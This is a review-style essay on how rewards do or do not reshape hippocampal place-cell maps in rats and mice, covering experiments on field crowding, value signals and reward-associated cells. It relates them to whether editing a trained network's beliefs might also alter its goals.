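# How Reward Reshapes the Hippocampal Map, and Whether Beliefs Can Be Edited Without Changing Goals

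## Place cells, rewards and three senses of entanglement

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the mammalian brain, important for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons fire only when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call such a neuron a place cell, and the area where it fires its place field. The fields of different cells overlap and together cover a whole room or track, so a researcher who records enough cells at once can tell from their firing where the animal is. For short, neuroscientists usually say that the hippocampus holds a map.

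In many experiments, the hippocampal map changes when rewards appear, move or vanish, but in others it hardly responds. This difference bears on how animals remember and plan, and a similar question arises in artificial intelligence. Trained neural networks also represent their world, and researchers have learned to edit some of these representations. They would like to change what a network represents as true, such as where an object is or where a door leads, without changing what it pursues. But if reward helps shape a representation of the world, editing that representation might also change the network's goals.

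### The hippocampal map

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971. They found eight in rats, each of which fired only or mostly when the rat was in a certain part of a testing platform and facing a certain way (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, 2018). O'Keefe and the psychologist Lynn Nadel then set out a theory based on such cells in a 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They took the term "cognitive map" from Edward Tolman, who had used it more loosely to explain how rats learn their way around.

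In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe the map of an environment as a set of place representations joined by the distances and directions between them. An animal forms the map by exploring. It can add a cue to the map after noticing it only once, whereas habits strengthen gradually with repetition. The map lets the animal take any open route to a place it cannot see. An animal without a map can still learn to turn right at a junction or approach a light, and O'Keefe and Nadel attributed much of the behavior of animals with hippocampal damage to such strategies.

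The theory included rewards from the start, as items on the map. O'Keefe and Nadel wrote that a hungry animal's brain can find a place with food on the map and then use the map to plan a way there. This suggests a division of labor in which the hippocampus holds where things are and some other system determines what the animal wants. It is a natural assumption, since a single map could then guide a rat to water when it is thirsty and to food when it is hungry. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) develop a version of this division for the whole brain. They assign needs such as hunger to the hypothalamus and brain stem, the state of the world to the hippocampus, rules and the value of the available options to the prefrontal cortex, and the final selection to the basal ganglia.

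The assignment is only approximate. Verschure and colleagues themselves think the hippocampus probably encodes goal sites more densely than neutral ones. Signals of need may also reach the hippocampus. The experiments in *Internal-state-dependent control of feeding behavior via hippocampal ghrelin signaling* suggest that part of the hippocampal region responds to ghrelin, a hunger hormone, and adjusts behavior toward food accordingly.

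Place cells can remap, meaning that they change where or how strongly they fire. Latuske and colleagues distinguish several kinds of remapping. Moving an animal from a round box to a rectangular one can cause global remapping, in which a cell's field in the first box does not predict where it will fire in the second, and the cell may not fire there at all. Partial remapping leaves many of the fields unchanged and often follows a change of color or smell. In rate remapping, the fields stay in place but the cells fire more or less strongly inside them. Rate remapping matters here because it allows the hippocampus to register a change in something other than position without losing track of position.

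Place fields also drift on their own. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* describes recordings from mice whose place fields were stable within a day but unstable across days. So finding a different map the day after moving a reward doesn't by itself show that the move caused the change.

Most of the experiments concern two regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Signals flow mainly from CA3 to CA1, a main output of the hippocampus, although both regions also receive input from the neighboring entorhinal cortex. CA3 neurons excite one another much more than CA1 neurons do. The two regions can respond differently to the same change. For instance, when rats explored similar boxes in two different rooms, unrelated sets of cells were active in CA3, while the sets active in CA1 overlapped. A finding about reward in one region therefore needs checking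 in the other.

### Two ways of recording

Researchers record place cells with two methods, and the choice affects what they can find. The older method uses fine electrodes to pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons with precise timing, and software then assigns each spike to a neuron. The newer method, calcium imaging, relies on the fact that calcium enters a neuron when it fires. Researchers make the neurons produce a protein that glows when this happens and film the glow through a microscope. *From Neurons to Cognition*, an overview of these technologies, ranks electrodes as the most direct measure.

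Calcium imaging records many cells at once and can follow the same ones over days or weeks. This is hard with electrodes and very useful for learning what a given cell does after its reward has moved. But the imaging signal is delayed and blurred. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, measured the effect in the motor cortex of mice. With electrodes, 31 percent of neurons switched their preference between two kinds of trial partway through. With a common calcium sensor, in a matched population doing the same task, only 4 or 5 percent did, and software that infers spikes from the fluorescence recovered at best about half of the shortfall. These were not place cells, but when two laboratories count different numbers of reward-sensitive cells in the hippocampus, their equipment may explain part of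 the difference.

### Reward, goal and value

A rat that has learned that a dish in the north-east corner of a box holds food will ignore the corner after eating its fill. It still knows where the food is, and will go straight there if it is put in the box hungry the next day. The food is the reward, which is what the experimenter delivers. A goal is a place or outcome that the animal seeks, so the corner is not a goal while the rat is full. Value is how much future reward the animal can expect from a place or outcome, and even places that hold no reward can have it. For the hungry rat, a gap in a barrier on the way to the corner has value, although the gap has never held food. A full stomach lowers what the food is worth to the rat, and so lowers the value of the gap, but it doesn't change the rat's belief about where the food is.

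Researchers who build artificial agents that learn from reward distinguish reward from value in much the same way. In teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), a reward function indicates what is good immediately, and a value function indicates what is good in the long run.

Verschure and colleagues describe a sharper version of the well-fed rat example that psychologists use as a test. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, pairs the food with a treatment that causes nausea, and then puts the rat back in front of the lever. A rat acting out of habit still presses, but one acting toward a goal holds back, as rats are able to do. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* restates Dickinson and Balleine's formal definition behind the test, in which a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action will bring about with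 the value of that outcome. Knowledge and value can thus be separated in behavior, though they could still depend on the same neurons.

### Three senses of entanglement

Calling the hippocampal map "entangled" with reward can mean at least three things. Dependence in learning means that the location of reward partly shaped the map. Mixed coding means that the same cells, or the same units of an artificial network, carry information about both the world and reward. Coupled effects means that an edit meant to change a belief also changes what the system pursues.

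The first does not imply the second. Suppose a rat spends most of its first week in the north-east corner because the food is there, and ends up with many place fields in that corner and few elsewhere. The experimenter then moves the food to the south-west corner, and the fields stay where they are. Reward shaped this map, but at any given spot the cells now fire the same way whichever corner holds the food, so their firing doesn't indicate where the food is. Someone who surveyed the entire map might guess where the food used to be from the crowding of fields in the north-east.

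Mixed coding also does not imply coupled effects. Suppose a signal *p* depends on the rat's position and a signal *g* depends on which of two wells is its goal. One cell fires at a rate of *p* + *g* above its resting level, and another at *p* − *g*. Both cells are mixed, but half the sum of their rates above rest is *p*, and half the difference is *g*. If an experimenter raises both rates by *d*, *p* rises by *d* and *g* does not change. If the experimenter raises only the first cell's rate by *d*, *p* and *g* each rise by *d*/2.

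Something like this arrangement exists in CA1. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues, 2026), rats ran along a track on which the middle goal changed from one block of trials to the next. Many cells changed their firing rate with the goal but kept their fields, and across the population the signals for position and for goal lay along nearly perpendicular directions, like *p* and *g*. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, weakened the goal signal but not the spatial one. This is good evidence that the two signals can be separated, but silencing a source of the goal signal cannot test whether a belief edit could change the spatial signal and leave the pursuit of the goal alone.

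The arithmetic also assumes a particular read-out, meaning what a later stage extracts from the cells' activity. The even-handed edit is clean only if the later stage takes the difference between the two cells as its goal signal. If the circuit that selects the rat's next move receives input from the first cell alone, a rise in *p* affects that circuit just as a rise in *g* would. The brain may therefore fail to separate the two signals even when an experimenter's decoder separates them perfectly.

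Coupled effects do not require mixed coding. Trouche, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *A Hippocampus-Accumbens Tripartite Neuronal Motif Guides Appetitive Memory in Space*, found that a direct connection from CA1 to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, allows mice to act on memories of rewarded places. Cells in the accumbens might, for example, come to respond to the CA1 pattern for the north-east corner. An experimenter who rewrote that pattern only to correct the map could then disconnect the corner from the value the mouse had learned to attach to it, even though no CA1 cell carried a reward signal.

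If an edit makes a rat believe that its food has moved to another corner, and the rat runs there, its behavior and the place it seeks have changed, but it is still after food. A changed belief should have this effect. The worrying cases, which would count as coupled effects, are those where the rat loses interest in food or starts to seek the corner for its own sake, whether or not there is food in it.

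This third sense matters most to someone editing a trained network, because correcting a fact defeats the purpose of the edit if it also changes an aim. Training is usually over by then, so reward's past influence on the representation does no harm in itself. Mixed units spoil edits that overwrite one unit at a time, but they still allow edits spread across many units, as with the two cells above.

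Most recordings in animals cannot settle that question. Comparing the map before and after a reward moves can reveal dependence in learning, and comparing a cell's firing at one spot under different reward conditions can reveal mixed coding. To find coupled effects, an experimenter has to change the map and then measure what the animal pursues. Recordings can still help the editor predict where problems are likely and which edits are too crude to work.

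### Four ways a goal might show

O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, reviewed some thirty studies of goals and rewards in the hippocampus and sorted the possible effects into four:

- Place fields crowd at the goal, because existing fields move toward it or new ones form there.
- Cells with fields elsewhere fire differently depending on whether the animal is heading for the goal.
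- Some cells are dedicated to the goal.
- Some cells signal the direction of the goal or the distance to it.

O'Keefe and Krupic are defending the cognitive map theory against a broader view, associated with Howard Eichenbaum and Neal Cohen, that the hippocampus relates all kinds of information and space has no special standing. They argue that apparent responses to odors, objects or rewards nearly always turn out to depend on the animal's location once somebody tests them in more than one location. Both camps accept that hippocampal cells carry information about more than position, but they disagree about whether a reward signal is ever independent of location.

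Crowding, or over-representation, is the most familiar of the four effects and the most direct sign of dependence in learning, but it does not appear consistently. According to the review of earlier work in *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, the studies that report crowding generally had animals run the same paths repeatedly. Crowding did not appear when animals had to keep planning new paths to the goal from many starting points.

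When a rat on the shared stem of a maze is about to turn left rather than right, both its route and its destination are different, so a difference in place-cell firing could depend on either. Firing that depends on destination would be a clear case of mixed coding, but *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* attributes the difference to the route.

A dedicated goal cell would fire at every goal and nowhere else, and such cells are scarce. O'Keefe and Krupic count thirteen studies that found goal-related firing and sent the animal to more than one goal. In twelve of them, the hippocampus represented different goals differently. The exception is the small population that Jeffrey Gauthier and David Tank named reward-associated cells, which fire near the reward wherever the experimenter puts it. A cell that encoded only reward would be the opposite of mixed coding, and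 someone editing beliefs could leave it alone.

Evidence for the fourth effect has grown since O'Keefe and Krupic's review. They cited cells in bats tuned to the direction and distance of a goal, but in rats the evidence was weaker for direction than for distance. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, then recorded CA1 cells in rats choosing their way across a maze of hexagonal platforms. Each cell's firing depended on the rat's heading as well as its position, and the cell's preferred headings converged on a point. These points were centered near the goal and shifted toward its new location when the experimenters moved it. This is a strong form of mixed coding, since the same cells that represent where the rat is also help indicate which way it should go.

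O'Keefe and Krupic stress that all four effects are hard to isolate in practice because an animal behaves differently once there is a goal. It visits some places more than others, approaches them from fewer directions and changes speed on the way. Waiting can also matter, since studies that had rats pause for two seconds at a goal found extra firing there, while one that required only one second found none. A cell that seems to respond to a goal may be responding to the rat slowing down, and an experimenter has to rule that out before attributing the firing to the reward.

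## Counting place fields near goals and varying what goals are worth

To measure crowding, an experimenter records many place cells, marks the center of each place field on a plan of the room or track, and calculates the share of centers near the goal. Suppose a circle around a food dish covers 10 percent of the floor and contains 20 percent of the centers. The dish may be in a corner that would have extra fields even without food, so the experimenter should also look at similar corners, or at the same corner before the animal learned about the dish. Neither comparison is perfect, because similar corners may differ in unnoticed ways and a change over time may have nothing to do with the dish.

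### A hidden platform in a ring of water

The early evidence conflicted. In 1989 Breese, Hampson and Deadwyler reported, in *Hippocampal place cells*, that they could move place fields by changing where rats found water. Their rats drank at five places on an open platform. When water appeared at these places at random, most cells fired at one of them. When the experimenters gave water at only one place, most of the cells they tested shifted their fields there. A year later Speakman and O'Keefe moved the goal on a plus-shaped maze and found that the place fields stayed where they were. This second result prevailed for a time. *Using hippocampal 'place cells' for navigation, exploiting phase coding*, a model from 1992, lists it among the facts about rats that a theory of navigation has to accommodate.

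Hollup and colleagues (2001) returned to the question with a water maze, a pool of cloudy water in which a rat has to find a platform just below the surface. In an ordinary pool, a trained rat swims straight to the platform, which leaves little data on place fields elsewhere. Hollup and colleagues therefore confined the rats to a ring-shaped corridor and kept the platform out of reach until the rat had swum at least one lap. The platform was always in the same place for nine rats and varied in location for four. On every fourth trial it stayed out of reach for a full minute. The analysis used only those minutes, when the rats were looking for the platform but had not reached it.

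The nine rats whose platform stayed in one place supplied 80 cells. If the cells' fields had been spread evenly, each of six equal segments of the corridor would have had about 13 cells. The platform's segment had 27, and the others had between 8 and 14. When the corridor was divided into twelve segments instead, the platform's segment had 19 cells and each of the others had between 3 and 9. Different rats had the platform in different quarters of the ring, and the excess was at the platform in all four, so the room itself did not cause it. Among the rats whose platform moved, no part of the corridor had extra fields, although these rats also swam laps and escaped onto a platform.

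The rats slowed down and lingered where they expected the platform, which could have inflated the count by giving the experimenter more chances to detect a field there. A lingering rat may also turn around. Many place cells in a corridor fire in only one direction of travel, so turning reveals fields that swimming steadily past would not. Hollup and colleagues discarded all swimming in the less usual direction and still found 24 cells in the platform's segment, against 9 to 14 elsewhere. They also found no relation to swimming speed. Of the 19 cells with fields right at the platform, 12 became less active once the rat climbed onto it, so they were probably not responding to the escape itself.

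Moser and Paulsen take the result to mean that which cells are active at a place depends on what the animal associates with it. This is reasonable, but Hollup and colleagues began recording after the rats had finished most of their training, so they could not watch the crowding develop.

### New goals every day

Dupret, O'Neill and colleagues (2010), in *The reorganization and reactivation of hippocampal maps predict spatial memory performance*, did watch it develop. Their rats searched a cheeseboard, a round board 120 cm across with 177 shallow wells, three of which held hidden food. The baited wells stayed the same for about 40 trials and changed the next day. On each trial the rat left a start box, collected the food and returned to the box for one more pellet. The experimenters scattered food dust over the board and turned it between trials so that the rats could not find the food by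 smell. Before the trials and again two hours after them, each rat explored the board for about 25 minutes with no food on it. These probe sessions tested the rat's memory and gave the experimenters two maps to compare, neither affected by eating.

The rats learned quickly. The distance they ran to find all three pellets fell by more than half after the first trial and leveled off within a few more trials. In the second probe they crossed the new wells more often than the previous day's.

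In CA1, the share of place cells with a field centered within 10 cm of one of the day's wells rose from about 0.09 in the first probe to 0.20 in the second. Circles of that radius around the three wells cover about 8 percent of the board, so 0.09 is close to what evenly spread fields would give. In CA3 the share hardly changed, from 0.10 to 0.11. In *Who moved my cheese (again)?*, a commentary on the experiment, Jeffery and Cacucci (2010) treat the CA3 figures as a check on the method, because if the rats' uneven exploration had only made the fields appear to crowd around the wells, it should have done so in both regions.

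The CA1 share grew gradually over the 40 trials. Late in learning, it predicted how often the rat would cross the wells in the second probe (r = 0.51), accounting for about a quarter of the variation in crossings. The share early in learning did not predict crossings.

In a control, Dupret and colleagues stood a plastic tube beside each baited well, so the rats could run from tube to tube without having to remember anything. The rats ate as much as before, ran similarly efficient routes, moved at similar speeds and spent as long at the wells. But in the probe, with the tubes removed, they showed no preference for the places where the tubes had been, and the share of CA1 cells representing those places had not risen. These results count against the idea that eating at the wells, spending time there or repeating the same paths explains the crowding. The start box provides similar evidence,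 since it supplied a pellet on every trial but the share of CA1 cells representing it did not reliably change, perhaps because the rats had nothing new to learn about it.

Dupret and colleagues also gave some rats CPP, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. These are proteins at the connections between neurons, and many lasting changes in those connections depend on them. The drugged rats learned the wells as fast as the others, and their CA1 fields also crowded around the wells during the trials. Two hours later, both the crowding and the rats' memory of the wells were gone. The new map therefore needs these receptors to last, but not to form. Losing the map and the memory together suggests that they are connected, but it can't show that one supports the other, because the experimenters injected the drug into the body and it could reach connections all over the brain.

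Jeffery and Cacucci raise a harder problem, which is that a rat has to pay attention to landmarks around the room to find an unmarked well, but not to run to a tube. Attention might make those landmarks influence place cells more strongly, especially near the wells. This would draw place fields toward the wells, while attention separately helped the rat remember. The tube control cannot rule this out, because it removed the need for attention along with the need for memory.

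Dupret and colleagues reply that the crowded map came back in the second probe, when there was no food to attend to. For attention alone to explain this, the rats would have to distribute their attention over the board as they had during learning. Their cells also reactivated the patterns for the wells while the rats rested in the start box, away from the board. This is a good argument that the map preserved something learned, but it leaves open whether attention shaped the map in the first place, as Dupret and colleagues accept.

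Jeffery and Cacucci also note that each field moved only a little, slowly and steadily throughout the session, whereas the rats knew the wells after a handful of trials. Crowding therefore cannot be what first allowed the rats to find the food. It might help them remember its location later, or it might be a by-product of learning elsewhere.

One weakness is the order of the conditions. The three rats that completed all of them did the marked wells first, the hidden wells next and the drug last, so some of the difference between marked and hidden wells could come from the rats' growing experience of the board.

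### Remembered goals without crowding

In other experiments, rats learned where a goal was, but few or none of their place fields moved. Kobayashi and colleagues (2003) rewarded rats by applying a small electric current to a part of the brain called the lateral hypothalamus. O'Keefe and Krupic describe three increasingly difficult tasks. The rats first wandered about an open space and received stimulation at random places, then shuttled between two goals, and finally had to visit one designated place repeatedly. Nearly all the place cells responded to the reward, but 92 percent of them did so only inside their own place fields, and the fields stayed the same from the first task to the second. In the third task, the fields of 19 percent of the cells shifted. None of the cells responded at both goals.

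*Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (Pfeiffer, 2022) comes closest to repeating Dupret and colleagues' experiment with a different outcome. Four rats searched a 2-by-2-meter arena with 36 identical wells for chocolate milk. One well was the goal for the day. After the rat drank there, Pfeiffer filled a different well chosen at random, then refilled the goal well once the rat had found the other one. The rats' routes to the goal stopped improving after about six trials. They also understood the alternation, since they didn't keep returning to the goal well when the milk was elsewhere.

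Pfeiffer recorded 1,188 place cells in CA1, and 44 of them fired most strongly at a spot closer to the goal well than to any other well. That is slightly more than the 33 expected from an even division among the 36 wells, but a doubling like the one on the cheeseboard would have meant 66. The total firing of all the recorded cells was also about the same at the goal well as at the others. As the rats learned, place cells fired faster inside their fields throughout the arena. An experimenter who compared firing before and after learning only at the goal would have seen an increase and might have attributed it to the goal.

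In Pfeiffer's recordings, cells representing the distant goal well did take part in ripples, from early in learning. Ripples are brief bursts, common when a rat pauses, in which many place cells fire almost together. In most of the ripples that Dupret and colleagues recorded while rats rested after learning, the firing pattern matched the pattern for one of the day's wells. The more often it matched a particular well, the more often the rat later crossed that well. In both experiments, then, ripples represented a newly learned goal, but the results differ on whether place fields move toward it.

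A third experiment, reported in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2019), separated the goal from the place where the rat ate. In a round arena 76 cm across, a rat went to either of two unmarked zones and waited there for two seconds. An overhead dispenser then dropped a pellet, which rolled to an unpredictable spot, so the rat did not regularly eat at either goal. Searching for pellets also took the rat all over the arena, which let the experimenters map place fields everywhere in it. Six rats trained for about six weeks before surgery, and the experimenters then recorded 104 place cells from them, 59 in CA1 and 45 in CA3, with 134 fields in total.

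Duvelle and colleagues compared the two goals with two areas of the same size, a quarter turn around the arena, where nothing happened. They found no reliable crowding of place fields in either region. Cells with fields overlapping a goal fired no faster there than cells with fields overlapping a comparison area.

The data from Duvelle and colleagues exclude very heavy crowding of fields at the goals, but not the amount that Dupret and colleagues reported. Only 34 fields had their centers inside any of the four goal and comparison areas, and 22 of these were in the goals. If each field were equally likely to land in a goal or a comparison area, 22 or more would fall in the goals about 6 percent of the time. If the goals had twice as many fields as the comparison areas, they would contain about 67 percent of these fields on average, close to the 65 percent observed. Of all 134 fields, 56 percent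 were nearer to a goal than to a comparison area. Pfeiffer's larger sample is better evidence that rats can remember a goal without crowding.

The goals did affect firing while a rat waited in them. Cells whose fields lay elsewhere fired a few extra spikes, at a median of 0.22 per second in one goal zone and 0.33 in the other, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 in the comparison areas. This firing built up after about a second of waiting and was absent when the rat ran through without stopping. Averaging all the spikes in each part of the arena could have made it look like place fields crowding near the goals. Duvelle and colleagues avoided this by mapping fields only while the rat was moving faster than 15 cm per second.

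Duvelle and colleagues suggest that this firing may confirm to the rat that it is in the right place. O'Keefe and Krupic suspect that it comes from the waiting, but they cite an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues that complicates this view. In that experiment, rats waited five seconds at each of several goals on a circular track. Some cells fired at one goal and some at more than one, but none fired at every goal, even though the rats did the same thing at all of them.

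### Task differences that might explain the disagreement

Duvelle and colleagues surveyed previous studies and found the link between crowding and repeated paths described earlier, along with other differences. Most experiments that found crowding gave the reward at the goal itself, and some introduced something new, such as a different goal location. Experiments that found no crowding, including Speakman and O'Keefe's plus-maze experiment, tended to have animals alternate between seeking a goal and foraging, or to deliver the reward away from the goal.

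Pfeiffer's later experiment helps to separate these factors. As on the cheeseboard, the rat had to remember a new rewarded goal each day. But it set out for the goal from a different place each time, because its previous drink had been at a random well. On the cheeseboard, the rat always started from the box and soon settled into a regular route.

| Experiment | Goal must be remembered | Usual path | Reward at the goal | Crowding |
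|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollup and colleagues, constant platform | Yes | Laps of a ring | Yes | Yes |
| Hollup and colleagues, varying platform | No | Laps of a ring | Yes | No |
| Dupret and colleagues, hidden wells | Yes | Repeated route | Yes | In CA1, not CA3 |
| Dupret and colleagues, marked wells | No | Repeated route | Yes | No |
| Pfeiffer | Yes | Varied | Yes | Little or none |
| Duvelle and colleagues | Yes | Varied | No | None detected |

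In these six cases, crowding appeared only when the rat both had to remember the goal and kept taking much the same path past or toward it. A T-maze experiment that O'Keefe and Krupic describe fits this account. Lee, Griffin and colleagues (2006) had rats alternate between the left and right arms, which requires a rat to remember its last choice. Over the session, many fields on the shared stem gradually shifted toward the goal. The fields did not shift forward when rats ran around one half of the maze without alternating, even though the rats were repeating a path.

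It is uncertain why the combination would matter. Perhaps a rat on a familiar route meets the same landmarks in the same order each time, and remembering the goal leads it to attend to them. Small changes in the connections onto place cells would then add up instead of canceling out. A direct test would vary the route and the need for memory independently, which none of these experiments did.

Recording depth could also contribute. Danielson and colleagues found that a goal affected CA1 cells deeper in the layer of cell bodies more than those nearer the surface, so two laboratories recording at slightly different depths might get different results from the same task. The task can also alter the map independently of the goal. Markus, Qin and colleagues (1995), in *Interactions between location and task affect the spatial and directional firing*, found that place cells were more selective for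 the rat's heading when it searched along a fixed route than when it foraged at random, and that switching tasks moved about a third of the fields. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers could therefore mistake a change in what the rat was doing for an effect of what it had learned.

Pfeiffer looked for this effect by drawing each cell's map twice, once from periods when the rat was heading for a goal and once from periods when it was foraging. Duvelle and colleagues did the same, and in both experiments the two maps were alike. Duvelle and colleagues suspect that place cells switch maps when one task lasts for a whole block of trials, but keep a single map when the animal alternates between tasks every few seconds.

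### Changing the payoff

Where goals do attract place fields, they might do so regardless of how much reward they provide. To test this, Duvelle and colleagues built a task in which the reward changed while the goals stayed in place. A recording day had four 16-minute sessions. In the first, a visit to either goal zone gave the rat one pellet (1:1). In the second, one zone gave nothing (1:0). In the third, both gave one pellet again, and in the fourth, the other zone gave nothing (0:1). Other days followed the same sequence, except that in the second and fourth sessions one zone gave three pellets and the other gave one (1:3, then 3:1). Nothing marked the changes between sessions, so a rat could learn of them only from the number of pellets it received.

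In each unequal session, the rats came to prefer the richer zone, usually within minutes, and spent more time there. They still sometimes visited the poorer zone, partly because a zone that had just given a reward would not give another for five seconds. They moved at the same speed while waiting in either zone, about 10 cm per second, so speed could not explain a difference in firing.

Duvelle and colleagues then looked for an effect of value in nearly every form it might take:

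- The fields did not move. Each cell's map in the first equal session correlated with its later maps at an average of 0.69, whether those came from equal or unequal sessions.
- Place cells with fields at the goals fired at similar rates in the richer and poorer zones.
- The extra spikes during the wait were no more frequent in the richer zone.
- Firing was no more variable from one pass through a field to the next than it was in equal sessions.

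When a goal's payoff changed, 17.5 percent of individual cells recorded in the 1:0 sessions and 25 percent of those in the 1:3 sessions changed their firing at that goal. But each cell had several chances to show a change. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 10 percent of cells would appear to change at least once in two tests by chance, and about 19 percent in four. A cell that encoded value should change in the same direction each time, but none of the 29 cells recorded repeatedly under the same payoffs did.

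This null result is stronger than the one on crowding because it comes from comparing each cell with itself. It is also more convincing because rats spent longer in the richer zone, and the map stayed the same despite the increases in both value and time. If more fields had appeared there, either increase could have been responsible.

The one slight exception was that firing fell less sharply after a wait in an unrewarded zone than it did when a pellet dropped. On unrewarded trials, the dispenser was silent and the rat next crossed to the other zone instead of searching for food. Either could explain the difference.

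Duvelle and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus provides a value-free map and that other regions, such as the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, attach value to places on it. They recorded only from the dorsal hippocampus, the part most studied in navigation research, so the conclusion may not hold for the rest of the hippocampus. Even a value-free map would not rule out coupled effects on beliefs and goals.

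Several experiments appear to contradict them. Lee, Ghim and colleagues (2012) varied the probability of reward in the two arms of an automated T-maze. According to O'Keefe and Krupic's summary, 15 percent of CA1 cells and 11 percent of cells in the neighboring subiculum fired in ways that reflected the value of the reward and the rat's current or previous choice. A later experiment by some of the same researchers found stronger signals about outcomes in CA1 than in CA3. Tryon and colleagues (2017) had rats choose between a door that always led to a small reward and a door that sometimes led to a large one. When the large reward came only 12.5 percent of the time, place cells at the goal fired more than usual, but only on the trials when the rat received it.

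As a rat approaches a door that gives a reward one time in eight, the door's value is the same whether or not that trial will be rewarded. Firing that differs between rewarded and unrewarded trials must therefore reflect the outcome, or some sign of it, rather than the value the rat had assigned to the door. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that an unexpected reward triggers a chemical signal in the brain that briefly excites place cells. Their own analysis concentrated on the wait, before the rat knew what it would get, and their rats ate somewhere else, so they could easily have missed the kind of response to outcomes that Tryon and colleagues found.

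Duvelle and colleagues also point out that the mazes in which others found value signals made few spatial demands. A rat choosing between two arms does not have to locate an unmarked place, so its hippocampus might be freer to represent other things. If so, value should also have affected place firing in Tabuchi, Mulder and Wiener (2003), an experiment with few spatial demands that Duvelle and colleagues cite in support. That experiment varied the number of drops of water that rats received at different places and found no effect of value on place firing.

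Another difference, how predictable the reward was, may be more important. Tabuchi and colleagues and Duvelle and colleagues varied the amount of reward, which a rat can learn to predict exactly. Lee, Ghim and colleagues and Tryon and colleagues varied its probability, so the rats could never be sure what was coming and learned something from every visit. If this difference matters, signals about outcomes, choices and surprise would be common in the second pair of experiments and rare in the first. This is only a plausible reading, because there are just four experiments and they differ in many other ways. Running Duvelle and colleagues' task with zones that give a reward on only some visits would be an easy way to test it.

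The amount of reward does affect the hippocampus in at least one way. Duvelle and colleagues cite work showing that larger rewards change the ripples that follow and the sequences in which place cells fire during them. These ripples occur while the animal is eating, so they may be feedback about a reward already received. Still, they show that reward size can affect a cell's firing during a ripple without affecting the same cell's place field a moment earlier.

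### Why crowding does not measure value

The cheeseboard task shows that the number of place fields at a location does not measure how much the animal values it. The three hidden wells offered the same food, but the CA1 map did not represent them equally. The start box also provided food on every trial but gained no reliable share of the fields, and wells marked with tubes were rewarded just as well as hidden ones but gained none. The crowding of fields was associated with how well the rats later remembered the wells.

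The hippocampus could also encode a goal's value without having more place fields near it. Suppose two wells have ten place fields each, but one gives three pellets and the other gives one, and the cells at the richer well fire twice as fast. Counting fields would not distinguish the wells, but measuring firing rates would. This would be rate remapping, which is why Duvelle and colleagues had to examine firing rates as well as field positions. Counting fields near a goal can also miss the goal's representation entirely. The place cells that Ormond and O'Keefe recorded indicated the goal through the headings at which they fired, and such cells can have fields far from it.

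Hollup's and Dupret's results are evidence of dependence in learning, in the sense used earlier. Lee, Ghim and colleagues found some signs of mixed coding of place and value, and Duvelle and colleagues found none that lasted. Crowding can outlast the reward, at least for a while. In Dupret and colleagues' second probe, the fields stayed around the wells for the whole session although there was no food. But the rats could not know that the food was gone for good, and in some other experiments crowding faded after reward stopped.

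Different changes can also produce the same count. The rise from 9 to 20 percent on the cheeseboard could have come from existing fields moving toward the wells, from silent cells gaining new fields there, or from a few cells, like Gauthier and Tank's reward-associated cells, that fire near reward wherever it is. Dupret and colleagues could see some individual fields move within a day. But the three wells changed every morning, and the analysis did not establish whether the same cells had fields near the wells from one day to the next.

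## Following the same cells when the reward moves

An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by recording the same cells before and after moving a reward. The reward has to be hidden, because a cell whose field moved with a visible feeder might be responding to the sight of the feeder. If nothing marks the reward, the surroundings look the same before and after the move, and the animal has to discover the new location.

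Suppose a mouse runs laps of a 400 cm track, finds water at 366 cm, and has several cells with fields at 350 cm. The experimenter then moves the water to 166 cm. What happens to each field depends on what drives the cell:

- If landmarks drive it, the field stays at 350 cm.
- If the reward drives it, the field moves to 150 cm, which is still 16 cm before the water.
- If the cell needs both the landmarks at 350 cm and a reward just ahead, it falls silent or fires more weakly.
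- If the cell remaps for some other reason, its new field could be anywhere, including 150 cm by chance.

The earlier caution about behavior still applies, because the mouse's slowing and licking move with the reward.

### A small pool of cells near the reward

Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, did this experiment in virtual reality. Each mouse ran on a wheel with its head held still while a projector moved a patterned corridor past it. The corridor restarted at its end, so the track was in effect a loop. A tube that was always near the mouse's mouth delivered water when the mouse reached 366 cm in some blocks of laps and 166 cm in others. Nothing signaled a new block, but within two or three laps the mice usually began slowing down before the new location.

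In six mice, Gauthier and Tank imaged 19,618 cells in CA1 and the subiculum, which also carries output from the hippocampus. Nearly half had no place field, and another third had a field when the reward was at one location but not the other. About a fifth had a field in both conditions. Of these, roughly 56 percent kept their fields within 50 cm of the original location, 40 percent remapped to apparently random places, and 4.2 percent had fields near the water reward both times. These reward-associated cells made up 0.8 percent of all the cells recorded.

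If the randomly remapping fields had landed evenly around the track, only about 0.1 percent of the recorded cells would have had fields within 25 cm of the water in both conditions by chance. The group was also distinct, since cells that fired near the water at 366 cm tended either to stay there or to move all the way to the water at 166 cm.

About a third of the reward-associated cells fired before the water arrived in both conditions, and Gauthier and Tank used these cells to test whether slowing or licking could explain the firing. When mice paused elsewhere on the track, the cells stayed at their resting level. When the water came, the mice licked more than four times as often, but the cells' activity fell by almost half. The strongest evidence came from the mice's mistakes, such as slowing and licking at 166 cm when the water was at 366 cm. The cells were less than half as active during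 these mistakes as during correct approaches, although the mice behaved in much the same way.

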